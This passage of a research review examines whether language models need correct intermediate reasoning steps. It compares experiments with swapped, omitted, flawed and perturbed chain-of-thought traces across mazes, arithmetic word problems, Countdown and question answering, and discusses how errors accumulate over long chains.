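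On problems with twenty-three operations, 94% of the clean model's 1,735 valid traces led to the correct answer, compared with 32% of its 2,361 invalid traces. Part of this gap must come from the problems themselves, since a problem that is hard to write a valid trace for is probably hard to answer by any method. But the gap would be much smaller if the model's answers did not depend on its steps.

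### Mazes: irrelevant traces do as well as correct ones

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. The correct traces record the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet examined. It repeatedly examines the listed cell with the lowest sum of distance already travelled and estimated distance left, then adds that cell's free neighbours to the list. The trace lists each addition and examination, with the cell's coordinates and the two distances. After the trace, the model writes the path as a series of moves. An answer counts as correct if the path is legal and ends at the goal, even if a shorter path exists.

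The experimenters used five kinds of maze. Mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search contain no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. "Drunkard's Walk" mazes are caves carved by a random walk, and "Searchformer-style" mazes have walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the cells. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes of a single kind. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on all five kinds.

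| Trained on | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

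In these experiments, the form of the trace improves accuracy far more than its content does. Training on swapped traces raises the Wilson model's accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than training on correct traces does. In the Searchformer-style group, the swapped-trace model scores highest on every test set. On the unfamiliar Drunkard's Walk mazes it scores 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for the correct-trace model. Models trained from a different random start scored 87.8% and 66.3%, so the gap is not due to chance in a single run. This is the strongest small-model evidence for the view that the content of steps does not matter.

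Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of trace, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the share of swapped traces rose. Even a small share lowered it, and models with a quarter, a half and three quarters of their traces swapped scored 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0%. With all traces swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded that of the correct-trace model. They conclude that traces need to be consistent more than they need to be correct. The curve fits that conclusion, but the dip is evidence against the claim that content is irrelevant. If models never relied on the information about the maze in their traces, replacing a quarter of them should have made little difference. Alternatively, a model trained on mostly correct traces may learn to use them and then lose accuracy when it writes an irrelevant one, while a model trained only on irrelevant traces learns not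 to rely on them. The experiment cannot distinguish this from the simpler possibility that a mixture of traces is harder to learn.

Reinforcement learning on final answers widened the swapped model's lead over the correct-trace model. Valmeekam and colleagues trained both Wilson models on 10,000 further mazes with GRPO, a common RLVR method. Accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6% for the correct-trace model and from 83.3% to 99.5% for the swapped model. On depth-first mazes, where the two had started about level, the correct-trace model reached 62.4% and the swapped model 81.9%. The swapped model never wrote a valid trace. For the correct-trace Wilson model, the share of correct paths with a valid trace stayed at 97% to 98% on Wilson mazes, but for the correct-trace Searchformer-style model it fell by almost half.

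In an appendix to the maze paper, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with about twenty times as many parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A\* records written out in English. This time correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze. On depth-first mazes the scores were 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with the path alone. On Drunkard's Walk mazes they were 53.4%, 38.1% and 61.5%, so training on the path alone worked best there. The paper describes these results as preliminary and largely consistent with the others, because swapped traces still raised the model's score far above its level before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone raised it as much or more on four of the five kinds. In this larger model, then, swapped traces added almost nothing to what the model learned from paths alone, while correct traces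 helped on depth-first mazes. As Valmeekam and colleagues note, Qwen3-8B may have been trained on mazes before, and this could explain its high scores without traces.

### Why the two studies disagree

One explanation, which Puduppully and colleagues suggest but do not test, is that the unfamiliar mazes have a new layout on a grid of the same size, while the harder word problems need more serial computation. Their table partly supports this, because the gap between clean and swapped traces is already present within the training range. On problems with ten operations, which both models had practised, the clean model scores 100.0% and the swapped model 36.6%. The number of dependent operations seems to matter more than whether the problems are familiar.

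Valmeekam and colleagues tested a maze model on harder mazes than those it was trained on, but only a model with correct traces. They trained it on mazes whose A\* records have between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those with records of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those with 4,000 to 4,500. Correct traces did not give the model the general algorithm. How a model trained on swapped traces would perform on the same mazes is unknown, so the maze study lacks the comparison that produced the largest differences on word problems. Record length is also an imperfect measure of serial work, because many entries may cover side branches that a network could examine in parallel.

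A second difference is the form of the answer. An iGSM answer is one number, so the model has to compute it in a single pass if the trace does not help. A maze answer is a list of moves, so the model can work step by step as it writes the answer. This may be why irrelevant traces do not hurt in mazes, but it does not explain why they help, since the model trained on paths alone also writes a list of moves and solves only 10.0% of Wilson mazes.

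The benefit could come from the extra passes that thousands of tokens allow. As with the dots in the experiments by Pfau and colleagues, a model might use those positions for parallel work. A maze without loops suits this well, because a solver can block every dead end at once, then every new dead end this creates, and so on until only the route from start to goal remains. The number of rounds depends on the length of the longest side branch, which a fixed grid limits. Alternatively, the benefit may come during training. Any A\* record, even for the wrong maze, shows which coordinates are next to each other and how distances add up, so learning to predict such records could give the model a better internal map of the grid. Neither study includes a model trained on equally long strings of dots, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

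A valid trace also gives the model more help in iGSM than in the mazes. In iGSM, the last value in the trace is the answer, so the model only has to copy it. An A\* record does not list the path, so the model has to reconstruct it by tracing back from the goal through a record that is often hundreds of entries long. In 7% to 8% of all responses, the correct-trace models wrote a legal search followed by a path that did not match it. Correct records are also hard to write, whereas a swapped model can write any plausible search. About a third of the traces from the correct-trace models contained a malformed entry, against 4% to 10% for the swapped models, and Valmeekam and colleagues report that models often kept writing until they ran out of space. If correct steps in the mazes are hard to write and help only modestly, the comparison would be a poor guide to tasks where steps are short and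 lead directly to the result. This explanation is a guess that fits the error counts, and a version of the maze task with shorter, more direct traces would test it.

### Leaving steps out

The experiments so far corrupt steps, but *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes some of them. One task is to count the ways to reach a position on a line with jumps of one, two or three, when some positions are forbidden. The count for a position is the sum of the counts for the three positions before it, or zero if the position is forbidden. Starting at 0, with position 3 forbidden, there is one way to reach position 1, two ways to reach 2, none to reach 3, and 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 ways to reach 4. A complete trace lists each of these values. If a step is missing, the model has to compute that value internally before writing the next one.

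Wang and colleagues trained six-layer models from scratch for this task and for finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. For a third task, recovering linear equations from data and then applying them, they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small pretrained model, and tested two changes in the number of variables and equations.

| Task | Familiar problems, no trace | Familiar problems, full trace | New sizes, no trace | New sizes, full trace |
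|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paths | 83% | 100% | 21% | 81% |
| Increasing subsequence | 97% | 99.5% | 14% | 75% |
| Equations, first change | 39% | 100% | 2% | 95.9% |
| Equations, second change | 49% | 95% | 12.6% | 90.5% |

Scoring was stricter for the models trained with traces because it also checked intermediate values, so a lucky final answer did not count. Even after ten million examples, the models trained without traces solved only about 30% of problems at new sizes, though they were nearly perfect on familiar ones. When the experimenters randomly removed steps from the traces, the more they removed, the lower the accuracy on new sizes.

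In both tasks, the new sizes fell between the lengths used in training. The path-counting models trained on lengths 20 and 40 and were tested on length 30, while the subsequence models trained on lengths 4 and 16 and were tested on length 10. The results therefore do not show that traces help a model solve problems longer than those it trained on. Still, models without traces failed even at these intermediate lengths. They had apparently learned one rule for short lists and another for long ones, and neither worked in between.

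The experiment also does little to separate the effect of a step's form from that of its content, since removing a step removes both its tokens and its information. Random removal also makes the traces inconsistent, because the model has no way to predict which steps to write, and the maze results with mixed traces suggest that inconsistency itself hurts performance. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) reports that written intermediate steps speed up learning on questions that chain two facts together and extend that learning to out-of-distribution questions, but it also does little to separate form from content. A swapped-trace condition in either study would have shown how much of the gain came from the content of the steps.

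### When correct steps do not transfer

Training on valid traces can also fail to produce any generalization. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on short strings of letters with two operations. F1 moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem names two operations, and the trace gives the string after the first. For F1 followed by F2, the model is given APPL, writes NCCY and answers CCYN.

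The models got both the trace and the answer right every time on combinations of operations seen in training. They got both right 0.01% of the time on new combinations of the same two operations, and never when given an operation they had not seen. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

The separate scores for traces and answers show how the models failed. One model was trained on every combination except F1 followed by F1. Given that combination, it always wrote the correct intermediate string (NCCY for APPL) but almost always gave a wrong answer, even though it had often applied F1 as a second step after F2. Zhao and colleagues think that it applied the most similar combination from its training, F1 followed by F2. This is a counterexample to any claim that training on correct steps is enough for a model to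 generalize to new combinations.

Another model was trained only on F1 followed by F2 and tested on F2 followed by F1. Its intermediate strings were always wrong, but its answers were always right. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. A more ordinary explanation is that the model applied the operations in the order it had learned, since they give the same result in either order. It would then write NCCY instead of PPLA and correctly reach CCYN. Its steps would not follow the order in the question, but they would still be a valid calculation of the answer.

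The models generalized just as poorly to new lengths. After training on strings of four letters, they failed on strings of three and five, adding or dropping letters to make four. Models trained on only one number of operations failed on other numbers of operations. The pattern held for models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and two pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same data. Zhao and colleagues also prove that error on new problems is at most the training error plus terms for sampling and for the distance between the training problems and the new ones. But this bound holds for any model with a bounded error measure, with or without a chain of thought, so it is not evidence for or against written steps.

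The main experiments include neither swapped traces nor a no-trace baseline, so they cannot show whether correct steps helped, or whether they helped more than wrong ones would have. They do show that a model can learn to reproduce valid steps without learning the operations behind them. On iGSM, by contrast, the clean model solved 83.3% of problems five operations longer than any in training, and the difference may be due to iGSM's greater variety. Ye and colleagues estimate that iGSM can produce more than 90 trillion different solution patterns. The model that failed on F1 followed by F1 had seen three combinations of two operations, and with so few, memorising each combination works as well in training as learning what F1 does. Zhao and colleagues found that models quickly learned to solve the missing combination when it made up only about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples.

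## Pretrained models taught with correct and incorrect examples

The small models in the word-problem and maze studies were trained only on the traces in those studies. Pretraining data already includes a great deal of worked mathematics, so fine-tuning a pretrained model on a few thousand more traces may teach it new methods or only change how it writes. Pretrained models are closer to those used in practice, but their results are harder to interpret. If fine-tuning on wrong traces raises accuracy, the steps may have helped, or the model may have learned the layout of a solution and filled it in with arithmetic it learned in pretraining.

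### Solutions that all reach the wrong answer

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on solutions from people and from a larger model, usually Gemma-2-27B-IT. The human-written solutions were all correct. The larger model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers kept at most one attempt that reached the right final answer and at most one that did not. This gave them a right-answer set and a wrong-answer set from the same model.

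The table shows the highest test accuracy each model reached, in percent. MATH consists of competition problems. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. The Countdown benchmark has no human solutions.

| Task and model | Untrained, no examples | Untrained, four examples in prompt | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
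| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 9 | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

On GSM8K, models learned far more from traces that all ended in wrong answers than from correct human solutions, but those two sets differ in author as well as correctness. Comparing right-answer and wrong-answer traces by the same author isolates correctness better. Right-answer traces had no real advantage on GSM8K but a 16-to-20-point advantage on Countdown. On MATH, Chandra and colleagues retrained the Gemma model from five random seeds, and it averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 22.3% with right-answer traces. Switching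 from wrong-answer to right-answer traces therefore added about twice as much as switching from human solutions to wrong-answer traces.

Some of the other comparisons are weaker than they look. On MATH, Llama's best score was higher with wrong-answer traces than with human solutions, but its average in the paper was lower (15% versus 17%). On GSM8K, the larger model failed so rarely that the wrong-answer set had only 594 examples. The right-answer set was a random sample of the same size, so it may have covered easier problems. The paper also reports gains of 3 to 17 points over human solutions from faulty Python programs, but the prompt specified code with no comments or explanations. Those programs are wrong answers without preceding steps, so they provide little evidence about traces.

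### Why most of the steps can still be right

In one GSM8K problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, one bag tears, and half its sugar falls out. One solution with a wrong final answer correctly calculates that each bag held 6 kilos, that the torn bag lost 3 kilos, and that 3 kilos remain in it. It then mistakenly counts the untouched bags as 3 kilos each, for a total of 12 kilos instead of 21. Training a model on this solution therefore includes three correct steps as well as one mistake.

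A trace can also reach the right answer through invalid steps. Another problem is to count the ways a student can choose four courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. In one trace, the larger model counts the same three combinations three times and gets 9, which happens to be correct.

Chandra and colleagues checked a few traces by hand. Six of ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT had only minor problems, as did seven of ten from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Among ten right-answer traces from each model, four and two respectively contained faulty reasoning. Forty traces are too few for a reliable estimate, but they make the GSM8K result much less surprising. Sorting solutions by final answer leaves plenty of correct steps in the wrong-answer set and some bad ones in the right-answer set. (Sorting by graded steps is a different method of selection,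 with its own evidence.)

### Changing the wording and changing the steps

Chandra and colleagues suspected that the models learned less from human solutions because the style was unfamiliar. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT rewrite the human MATH solutions in its own words, keeping the same logical steps. With the rewritten solutions, accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. The 9B model's 37% was also higher than the 34% it reached with right-answer traces and the 32% it reached with wrong-answer traces.

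The rewriting was meant to keep the reasoning the same, so the improvement is good evidence that form matters. However, the rewriting may have changed more than style. In the paper's printed example, the rewrite, unlike the human solution, spells out the formula for the area of a circle and ends with the standard final-answer sentence specified in the test prompt. Some of the improvement could come from the extra detail or the more predictable answer format.

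In the next experiment, Chandra and colleagues kept the style but made the steps much worse. They asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for solutions in which every step used invented formulas and faulty reasoning. For example, if 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, 4 gallons need 3 lemons. The flawed solution to this problem multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26. The researchers mixed such solutions into the right-answer set in increasing proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

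The table includes the training loss at the start of fine-tuning, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. A lower loss means the text is closer to what the model might generate.

| Training solutions | MATH accuracy (%) | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right-answer traces | 23 | 0.57 |
| 25% fully flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% fully flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% fully flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
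| 100% fully flawed | 8 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary wrong-answer traces | 19 | 0.58 |
| Human solutions | 17 | 0.86 |

All the machine-written sets start with nearly the same loss, but accuracy after training ranges from 8% to 23%, so familiar style cannot explain the differences. The final answers alone cannot explain them either, because every trace in both the ordinary wrong-answer set and the fully flawed set ends in a wrong answer, yet training on the first gives 19% accuracy and training on the second gives 8%. The most obvious remaining difference is the quality of the steps. The model scored 12% before this training, so the fully flawed set made it less accurate.

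The mixture with 25% flawed solutions scored five points below the right-answer set, losing nearly half of what the right-answer traces had added to the untrained model's 12%. Chandra and colleagues describe the model as tolerant of moderate error because this mixture still did about as well as human solutions. But human solutions are a weak baseline, since they did no better than four examples in the prompt. The test used one small model and one benchmark, but accuracy fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions rose.

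### Question answering with checkable steps

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) kept every final answer correct and changed only the trace. Their models had to answer a question from a supplied text, and each trace gave the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. For example, a text lists a man's employers with dates, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace classifies the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes the sentence saying he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives the wrong relation and the wrong employer, but the final answer after it is still the museum.

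The experimenters used three collections of questions: CoTemp, about overlapping periods of time; MARCO, real search queries with web passages; and bAbI, artificial stories that test simple deductions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
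| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

In four of the seven comparisons by Bhambri and colleagues, models trained on incorrect traces were less accurate than models trained on correct ones, by 3 to 8 points. These four include both models on MARCO and the only larger model in the experiment. Bhambri and colleagues stress that incorrect traces do not necessarily reduce accuracy, and on CoTemp the two small models scored 11 and 6 points higher with incorrect traces than with correct ones.

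The column without traces is the most important. In five of the seven rows, the model did best or nearly best with no trace, and correct traces lowered its accuracy. These questions mostly require finding a sentence in the text, which involves little serial computation, so intermediate results had little to add. An experiment in which correct steps don't help cannot show whether helpful steps need to be correct. The exception is Qwen on MARCO, where correct traces added 23 points and incorrect ones added 17. About three quarters of that gain therefore did not require a correct trace. This is real evidence that form matters, although Qwen's starting score of 3.4% is strangely low compared with Llama's 33.4%.

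Correct traces may have done badly on CoTemp because the models learned to begin with a classification that they usually got wrong at test time. After training on correct traces, Qwen named the right relation only 47% of the time and the small Llama only 39%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama got it right 60% of the time, and writing correct-style traces lowered its score by less than one point, a smaller drop than for the other two models. Similarly, A\* records were hard to write in the mazes.

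Models trained on incorrect traces didn't always produce incorrect traces. On CoTemp, the small models trained to quote wrong facts still quoted the right one 57% and 74% of the time. On MARCO, they did so more often than the models trained on correct traces. They could therefore have used correct information when answering. On bAbI, they never quoted the right facts. There, Llama scored eight points lower than when trained on correct traces, and Qwen scored less than one point higher.

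Bhambri and colleagues also ran a statistical test on the small models trained with incorrect traces and found no significant association between a correct trace and a correct answer. They conclude that the two are independent, but such a test can't establish that. A weak association is also expected, because these models were trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers. The result does not show that models trained on correct traces ignore them.

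The same paper compares the short two-part traces with long ones from DeepSeek-R1, and most of the models learned better from the long ones. One hundred people, in four groups that each saw one type of trace, rated the long traces lowest for clarity, at about 3.4 out of 5, while the short correct ones mostly scored above 4.7. This is evidence that traces people find less clear can be more useful for training. It doesn't show whether the useful traces needed correct steps, because the experimenters kept only R1 traces that reached the right answer.

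### Altered digits and rearranged steps

The best-known claim that form matters more than content comes from *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematical traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They subtitled the preprint "Structure, not content, is what matters!" but dropped the subtitle from the published version.

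Training on the original traces raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 54.2% to 66.3%. (The paper gives the untrained average as 56.7%, which does not match the four scores it lists.) Training on an equal number of traces with wrong final answers gave 63.1%. Training on traces without the sentences containing words such as "wait" or "but", which often mark a change of direction, gave 63.0%. Li and colleagues also replaced digits in correct traces with random ones. Average accuracy was 64.5% with 20% of the digits replaced, 64.2% with 50%, 62.0% with 70%, and 2.7% with all.

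The sudden collapse suggests why the model tolerated so many wrong digits. With 70% replacement, some random digits match the originals, so each position still has the correct digit 37% of the time and each of the nine wrong digits 7% of the time. The correct digit remains by far the most common, as with the random errors that small transformers tolerated in arithmetic traces, and a model that can already do arithmetic should strongly favor it. With all the digits replaced, the correct one is no more common than any other. The resulting score, far below the untrained model's, shows that training on traces with the right words and layout but no reliable numbers can do great harm. However, a model that has learned to write random digits will also write them in its answer, so the collapse may reflect damaged output more than damaged reasoning.

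To change the structure, Li and colleagues had another language model divide each trace into long steps, with a new step at each check of earlier work or change of approach. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems, leaving the worked solution after the trace unchanged. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Change to the steps | One third changed | Two thirds changed | All changed |
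|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are much more sensitive to structure than to content, but the comparison depends on how much of the trace they altered. Changing a third of the steps lowered accuracy about as much as replacing 70% of the digits, and there is no common scale for comparing a share of steps with a share of digits. Small differences in the averages also mean little, because the AIME counts for a quarter of each average and has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three points on that test.

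A bigger problem with the label "structure" is that replacing steps is, in the terms of the wider dispute, largely a change of content. Each replacement step is coherent and comes from a correct solution, often in a similar style, but it has no connection to the problem being solved. Replacing every step is close to training on swapped traces, and it left the model about ten points below its untrained score. Unlike a full swap, it mixes steps from many problems, which also breaks the flow from each step to the next. The trained models showed this damage by introducing a "Case 2" with no "Case 1" before it.

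### Is the order of the steps form or content?

Shuffling changes only the order of the steps. Order is a matter of form when the steps are independent, such as two cases that a proof can take in either order. When a step needs an earlier result, the right order depends on the content of the problem, so shuffling does not test form alone. For example, the steps of the apple problem in reverse are "3 + 6 = 9. 23 − 20 = 3." Both equations are true, but the first uses a 3 that the trace has not yet computed. A model trained to write in this order has to do the subtraction internally, and so loses the benefit of writing it down.

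The responses of the model trained on shuffled traces fit this account. More than 92% of them began with a phrase of reconsideration, such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model wrote long answers with many such phrases, but its accuracy barely improved. The earlier finding that large models can read an answer from a finished trace with shuffled lines does not contradict this, because a finished trace already contains the intermediate results, while a model writing a trace must produce each result before using it.

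The deletion result does suggest that form matters in a broader sense, as the habit of trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Correct steps alone were not enough to teach this habit. With all the exploratory steps deleted, the model still trained on correct, detailed solutions, but its accuracy fell below its level before the training. Training on short solutions from another dataset also reduced accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on long traces raised it to 89.2%. On the AIME, the model wrote almost 16,000 tokens per problem after training on long traces, compared with about 700 after training on short solutions.

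### Invalid examples in prompts

Earlier research found a similar tolerance using examples in the prompt, without further training. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave models worked examples with invalid steps. The models kept more than 80–90% of the performance they had with valid examples. Relevance to the question and correct ordering of the steps mattered much more than validity. The models still reasoned coherently about the new question, so the result does not show how errors in their own reasoning affect performance.

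The percentage is a share of total performance, so it can overstate how much of the gain from reasoning steps remains when the examples are invalid. For example, if a model scores 50% with no steps and 60% with valid examples, keeping 90% of its performance with invalid examples means scoring 54%, which preserves only four of the ten points the steps had added.

*Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) followed up on this result by examining whether invalid reasoning could become useful if the prompt showed it next to valid reasoning. Later work on noise found that errors in examples can reduce accuracy. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) introduced NoRa, a benchmark that adds two kinds of noise to the reasoning steps of otherwise sound examples. Irrelevant thoughts are true but useless, such as a remark about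 the genes that siblings share in a puzzle about family roles. Inaccurate thoughts are relevant but false, such as "5 + 5 = 10" in base 9, where the sum is 11.

The base-9 example suggests why the studies could differ. If a model can already solve school word problems, the examples mainly prompt it to write out its working. In base 9, the examples also have to overcome the model's tendency to calculate in base 10, and an incorrect sum reinforces that tendency. Errors in examples should do more damage when the model depends on the examples to learn what the task is.

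### Does fine-tuning mainly bring out existing skills?

The main explanation for the fine-tuning results is elicitation. On this account, the model acquired the relevant skills in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it when and in what format to use them. Incorrect examples can then work nearly as well as correct ones, because the model does not need to learn the mathematics from them.

Li and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that training made successful solutions more frequent in models that could already find them occasionally. They got similar gains from LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, here fewer than 5% of the total. They also let the original models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Fine-tuned models did about as well in one attempt as the original ones did in 2 to 16. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B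 solved fewer than 10% of the problems on a hard olympiad test even with eight attempts, and it improved only slightly after training on correct long traces.

The maze model that Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B may be another case. It solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes before fine-tuning and 99.7% after training on paths alone, so they suggest it may have needed little more than the answer format. It reached 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped traces, so these mazes left almost no room for the content of the traces to make a difference. Mazes with randomly scattered walls were much harder for the model, which solved 0.2% with paths alone, 0.7% with swapped traces and 6.0% with correct ones.

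If elicitation is the main mechanism, the correctness of examples should matter little on tasks a model can already do and much more on tasks it cannot. The Countdown results fit this prediction. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B solved no Countdown problems without examples, and right-answer traces beat wrong-answer traces by 20 and 17 points, but had no advantage on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 69% on GSM8K, and neither right nor wrong traces improved its score by more than a point. The models trained from scratch on word problems are the extreme case, because they had no earlier skills to draw on, and irrelevant traces did not help them.

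Countdown is an imperfect test, though, because its wrong-answer traces never show a combination that reaches the target, the one step every solution needs. The models' low scores before training were also partly due to formatting, since four examples in the prompt raised Llama from 0% to 16%. A better test would give one model tasks of increasing difficulty, measure how often it solves each in repeated attempts, and then train it on correct traces, swapped traces and answers alone.

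Fine-tuning on fully flawed solutions made Gemma-2-2B worse than before, even though the solutions had a familiar style and the usual answer format. A strict version of the elicitation explanation, in which examples teach only format, cannot account for this result. Fine-tuning evidently teaches content too when the examples repeat it consistently enough, and invented formulas on every line give the model a bad method to imitate.

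Even if a model learns only the format from its examples, it may fill that format with correct intermediate results and depend on them for its answer. Chandra and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by final answers, which cannot reveal this dependence. Inserting errors while the model is working tests it better.

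## Errors inserted into a model's reasoning while it works

If a model uses its written steps, changing one of them should sometimes change the answer. How often this happens depends on how many later steps rely on the changed one and on whether the model corrects the error.

### How errors accumulate

If each step in an n-step chain is correct with probability p and the model never repairs an error, the whole chain is correct with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step chain is correct 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the longest chain a model completes with probability s is about ln s / ln p steps.

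Now suppose that the model repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. A step then leaves a lasting error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chain succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n.

| Accuracy per step | Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99% | 50% | 61% | 138 steps |
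| 99% | 80% | 82% | 346 steps |
| 99.9% | none | 90% | 693 steps |

A model that repairs four out of five errors can therefore write chains five times as long as a model that repairs none, with the same success rate. Many of its correct answers would follow invalid traces but still depend on the steps, as in the parity example, where errors cancel out.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Real errors cluster in hard problems. If one problem in ten has a 10% error rate per step and the others have none, the average is still 1%, but 90% of the 100-step chains contain no error, instead of the 37% the formula gives. A mistake can also make further mistakes more likely, which leaves the model with more to repair. An error is easier to repair when the correct value is still visible in the question than when the model has to calculate it again.

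### Changing one step in ordinary models

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning traces averaged four sentences. They had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, deleted everything after that sentence, and let the assistant continue.

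In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the question is what share of the whole population owns at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. The experimenters changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning but left the question unchanged. The model then calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

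The table gives the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the possible positions of the mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 23% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 7% |

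Mistakes mattered most in algebra, where the trace added the most accuracy, and least in school science, where the model could answer without a trace. LogiQA doesn't fit this pattern, because mistakes changed many answers there although traces barely helped. One reason may be that the model sampled its continuation at random, so on questions it usually gets wrong, some answers would have changed even without the mistakes. The measure also counts a change from one wrong answer to another. The 31% on LogiQA therefore does not establish that correct steps were useful there, but the contrast between algebra and easy science is too large to dismiss this way. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its trace when it can't do the task well without one. Consistent with this, they found that larger models often depended on their traces less than smaller ones did.

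Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, used a more precise version of the test on four collections of arithmetic word problems. They took traces that annotators had judged valid and changed a number in each, usually by 1 to 3. They checked by hand that the change would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it through. GPT-4 then continued the trace, and the table shows how often it still reached the right answer.

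| Kind of error | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopied a number given earlier | 99% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| Wrong result, stated once | 78% | 74% | 77% | 79% |
| Wrong result, stated and then repeated | 33% | 53% | 54% | 26% |

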